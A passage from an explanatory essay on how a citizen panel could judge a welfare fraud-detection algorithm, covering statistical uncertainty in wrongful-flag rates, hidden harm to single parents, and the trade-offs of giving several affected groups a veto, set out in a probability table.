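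The threshold alone therefore does not determine whether the system is released. If the rule requires only a measured rate of 3% or less, the system passes, and applicants bear the risk that the true rate is higher. If the whole interval must lie below 3%, the system fails, and the city may reject a good one. At a measured rate of 2%, the city would have to test about 1,200 eligible applicants before the top of the interval fell below 3%. It could do this without harming anyone if the results had no consequences for the applicants, as in Amsterdam's first test.

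The average may also hide a higher rate in one group. If 40 of the 200 applicants were single parents and all four wrongful flags fell on them, their rate would be 10%, with an interval of about 3% to 24%. If the panel had adopted a separate measure for single parents, it would reveal this.

Bachmann and colleagues expect such cases and would have people decide collectively whether the system has met the requirements. Here the panel could approve the system, refuse it or ask for a longer test. A statistician would need to explain the interval to the members, but the members would have to decide for themselves how much doubt to accept.

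By this stage everyone knows the result, so the old disagreements can return as arguments about how much proof is enough. The developer will point to the 2%, and members who never wanted the system will point to the 5%. The panel can limit this by deciding at the start what rate it will accept and how sure it must be that the system meets it. Amsterdam had decided neither when it dropped Smart Check because it could not rule out discrimination with certainty.

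### The price of many vetoes

Once applicants can block a system, other groups have reason to ask for the same power. For a welfare algorithm, seven groups might plausibly do so, including single parents, disabled people, migrants and caseworkers. If each group independently approved a good system 90% of the time, the chance that all seven would approve it is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. More than half of good systems would therefore be blocked.

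Vetoes look much better when the system is bad. If each group would mistakenly approve a bad system 30% of the time, all seven would approve it only about once in 5,000 cases. Other rules give up some of this protection to let more good systems through:

| Approval needed | Good system passes | Bad system passes |
|---|---|---|
| All seven groups | 48% | 0.02% |
| Any six | 85% | 0.4% |
| Any five | 97% | 3% |
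| Any four | Over 99% | 13% |
| One named group, plus any four of the other six | 89% | 2% |

Requiring six approvals instead of seven allows the release of most of the good systems that would otherwise be blocked, with little downside. But any six groups can then overrule the seventh, which may be the only one that the system harms. If nearly all the wrongful flags fall on single parents, the city learns more from their refusal than from the other six approvals. The last rule in the table addresses this by giving a veto to the group most exposed to harm and an ordinary vote to each of the others. It performs nearly as well as the rule of five, but the city must identify the right group beforehand.

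These figures assume that the groups judge independently. If they all study the same test results, they will tend to agree, and a good system's chance of unanimous approval could be as high as 90%. It could also be lower than 48%, because a group may veto a system it considers good in order to win something else, such as higher benefits. Limiting each veto to a stated harm would make such bargaining harder.

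A refusal also does not have to be final. The developer can correct the fault and ask again, which takes time but may produce a better system. If the two sides cannot agree, a neutral person can break the deadlock, as the chair of a German conciliation board does, but then the group no longer makes the final decision.
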